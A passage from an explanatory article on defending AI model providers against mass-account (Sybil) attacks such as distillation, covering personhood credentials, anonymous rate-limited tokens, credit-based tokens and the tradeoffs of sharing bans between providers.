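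When the holder signs up for a service, the credential produces a pseudonym specific to that service. The same person gets the same pseudonym every time, so the service can allow one account per person and keep out anyone it has banned, without learning who they are. Neither the issuer nor other services can link the pseudonym to the person's activity elsewhere, even if they work together.

The first account may cost the attacker no more than it would with a document check, but after a ban the attacker has to find another person.

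The number of accounts one person can open depends on how many issuers the provider accepts. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that people can choose one they trust and no single issuer has too much power. But if a provider accepts credentials from three issuers and cannot tell when credentials belong to the same person, one person can open three accounts. An attacker who needs 24,000 accounts then has to hire only 8,000 people.

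Personhood credentials work better for consumer services than for APIs. A company's software may send millions of requests on behalf of customers who never deal with the provider, so there is no obvious number of people to count. If the provider sets a company's limit by adding up its employees' caps, a small firm with a popular product gets too little, while a competitor with 10,000 employees could send 10 million queries a month under a monthly cap of 1,000 per person. If the provider instead gives businesses another way to get access, attackers will try to use it too.

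Adler and colleagues discuss four areas that need care: equal access to services that require credentials, free expression, the power of issuers and providers, and robustness to attack and error. An issuer's refusal matters more than one website's, because the person could lose access to every service that requires the credential.

### From one secret to a fixed number of tokens

If each person is limited to one account, the provider can still link all the queries made from that account. Anonymous rate limiting lets the provider enforce a cap without knowing which queries came from the same customer.

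Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues (2006), in *How to Win the Clone Wars*, described a dispenser that gives each user n single-use tokens and refills itself in every time period. The general method, as Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, summarize it, works as follows for a limit of K queries a day:

1. The customer registers once and receives a credential for a secret number s. At this step the issuer can check a document or anything else.
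2. For each query, the customer's software picks an unused counter i from 0 to K − 1 and computes a token, h = PRF(t, i ‖ s), where t is the date and i ‖ s means the counter followed by the secret. PRF is a pseudorandom function, whose results look like random numbers to anyone who does not know s.
3. The software sends the token with a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the provider that the token comes from a registered secret and a counter below K, without revealing either.
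4. The provider checks the proof and looks for the token in its list for that day. If the token is new, the provider adds it to the list and answers the query.

With K = 3, a customer can compute exactly three valid tokens a day. To make a fourth query, the customer would have to repeat a token, which the provider would notice, or use the counter 3, for which no proof exists. The next day, t changes and the same secret gives three new tokens. The tokens look random, so the provider cannot tell whether two of them came from the same customer.

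Some versions penalize users who exceed the limit. *Anonymous Single-Sign-On for n designated services with traceability* (2018) describes a scheme by Teranishi and colleagues in which a user stays anonymous for up to k uses, but anyone can identify a user who exceeds k. This would not deter a Sybil attacker, who can switch to another credential before reaching the limit.

Servers can check tokens fast enough for an AI service. In Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025), a server took about 0.7 milliseconds to check an Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC) token. Akama and colleagues avoid the proofs by letting a protected area of the provider's processor read a customer's secret and compute the token. One processor core can then handle about 13,900 requests per second, but customers have to trust the hardware to hide their secrets from the provider.

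Standardization of ARC has gone less well. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted ARC in October 2025, according to the IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*. But the draft standard, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026) by Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, had expired by September 2026, and the IETF lists it as a dead document.

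### What anonymity hides from the provider

The cryptography limits queries per credential rather than per person. Akama and colleagues prove that an attacker with N registrations gets at most K · N queries per period, and they assume that the identity check at registration prevents Sybil attacks. An attacker therefore needs as many credentials as they would need ordinary accounts with the same cap, and c is still the cost of passing the check.

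Unlinkable tokens also remove much of the provider's evidence. PRADA and Khilar's monitors depend on grouping queries by account, which the tokens prevent. Each query appears to come from a new customer, so an honest user looks the same as a Sybil attacker who uses a new account for every query. Detectors that pool queries across accounts, like Blacklight, would still work, and so would a search for a prompt that appears in thousands of requests.

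The IETF draft *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) acknowledges that anonymous authentication is incompatible with abuse controls that rely on knowing who the abuser is, and does not support lists of blocked users.

An ARC credential remains valid until its holder has used it up, so an attacker caught after ten queries can still send the other 990. Cloudflare describes an alternative, Anonymous Credit Tokens, that lets the provider block the attacker sooner. The customer's credential contains a balance that the provider cannot see. For each query, the customer proves that the balance is high enough, and the provider subtracts the credits for that query and returns a new credential with the remaining balance. If the provider thinks the query is part of an attack, it can refuse to return a new credential, and the customer loses the remaining balance.

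The provider can also deduct more credits for suspicious queries. Suppose each credential starts with 1,000 credits, and an ordinary query uses one while a suspicious one uses 50. An attacker whose queries all look suspicious gets 20 from each credential and needs 50,000 credentials for a million queries. An honest customer whose queries look suspicious 0.1% of the time still gets about 950 queries per credential. But an attacker whose queries look ordinary uses only one credit for each.

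This design also forces customers to send one query at a time, because each query needs the credential returned after the previous one. A person chatting with a model would hardly notice, but a company that sends hundreds of requests at once would need many credentials, as a Sybil attacker does.

### Sharing signals between providers

An attacker can often reuse whatever one provider requires for an account to open accounts with other providers. If a hired person costs $60 and can open accounts with six providers, each account costs $10. Suppose each provider bans the account after 100 queries. If the providers don't tell each other about bans, the attacker gets 600 queries for $60, or 10 cents each. If the first ban closes all six accounts before the attacker has used the others, the attacker gets 100 queries at 60 cents each. This matters for distillation because answers from any of the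 leading models may be good enough for someone trying to copy one.

An attacker who uses all six accounts at the same time would still get close to 600 queries, so the providers have to share bans quickly. They also need to agree on what to share. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. These can describe a campaign, for example by its network addresses or the wording of its prompts, without identifying every customer involved.

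Companies outside the AI industry can also help. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, and later shared further signals with industry partners and the authorities. WhatsApp could see how the scammers contacted their victims, which OpenAI could not learn from the scammers' prompts alone.

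When providers share bans, they also share mistakes. If each of six providers wrongly bans 0.1% of its honest customers, and the mistakes are independent, about 0.6% of honest people who use all six lose access to at least one. If every provider copies every ban, those people lose access to all six. A provider could instead treat another's ban as a reason to investigate, but this would give the attacker more time.

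Sharing bans also conflicts with the privacy that personhood credentials are meant to provide. A person has a different pseudonym at each service so that nobody can link their accounts, but this also prevents one provider from telling another whom it has banned. A group of providers could ask for a common pseudonym, which would let them share bans without knowing any names. It would also let them combine everything a person had asked any of them.
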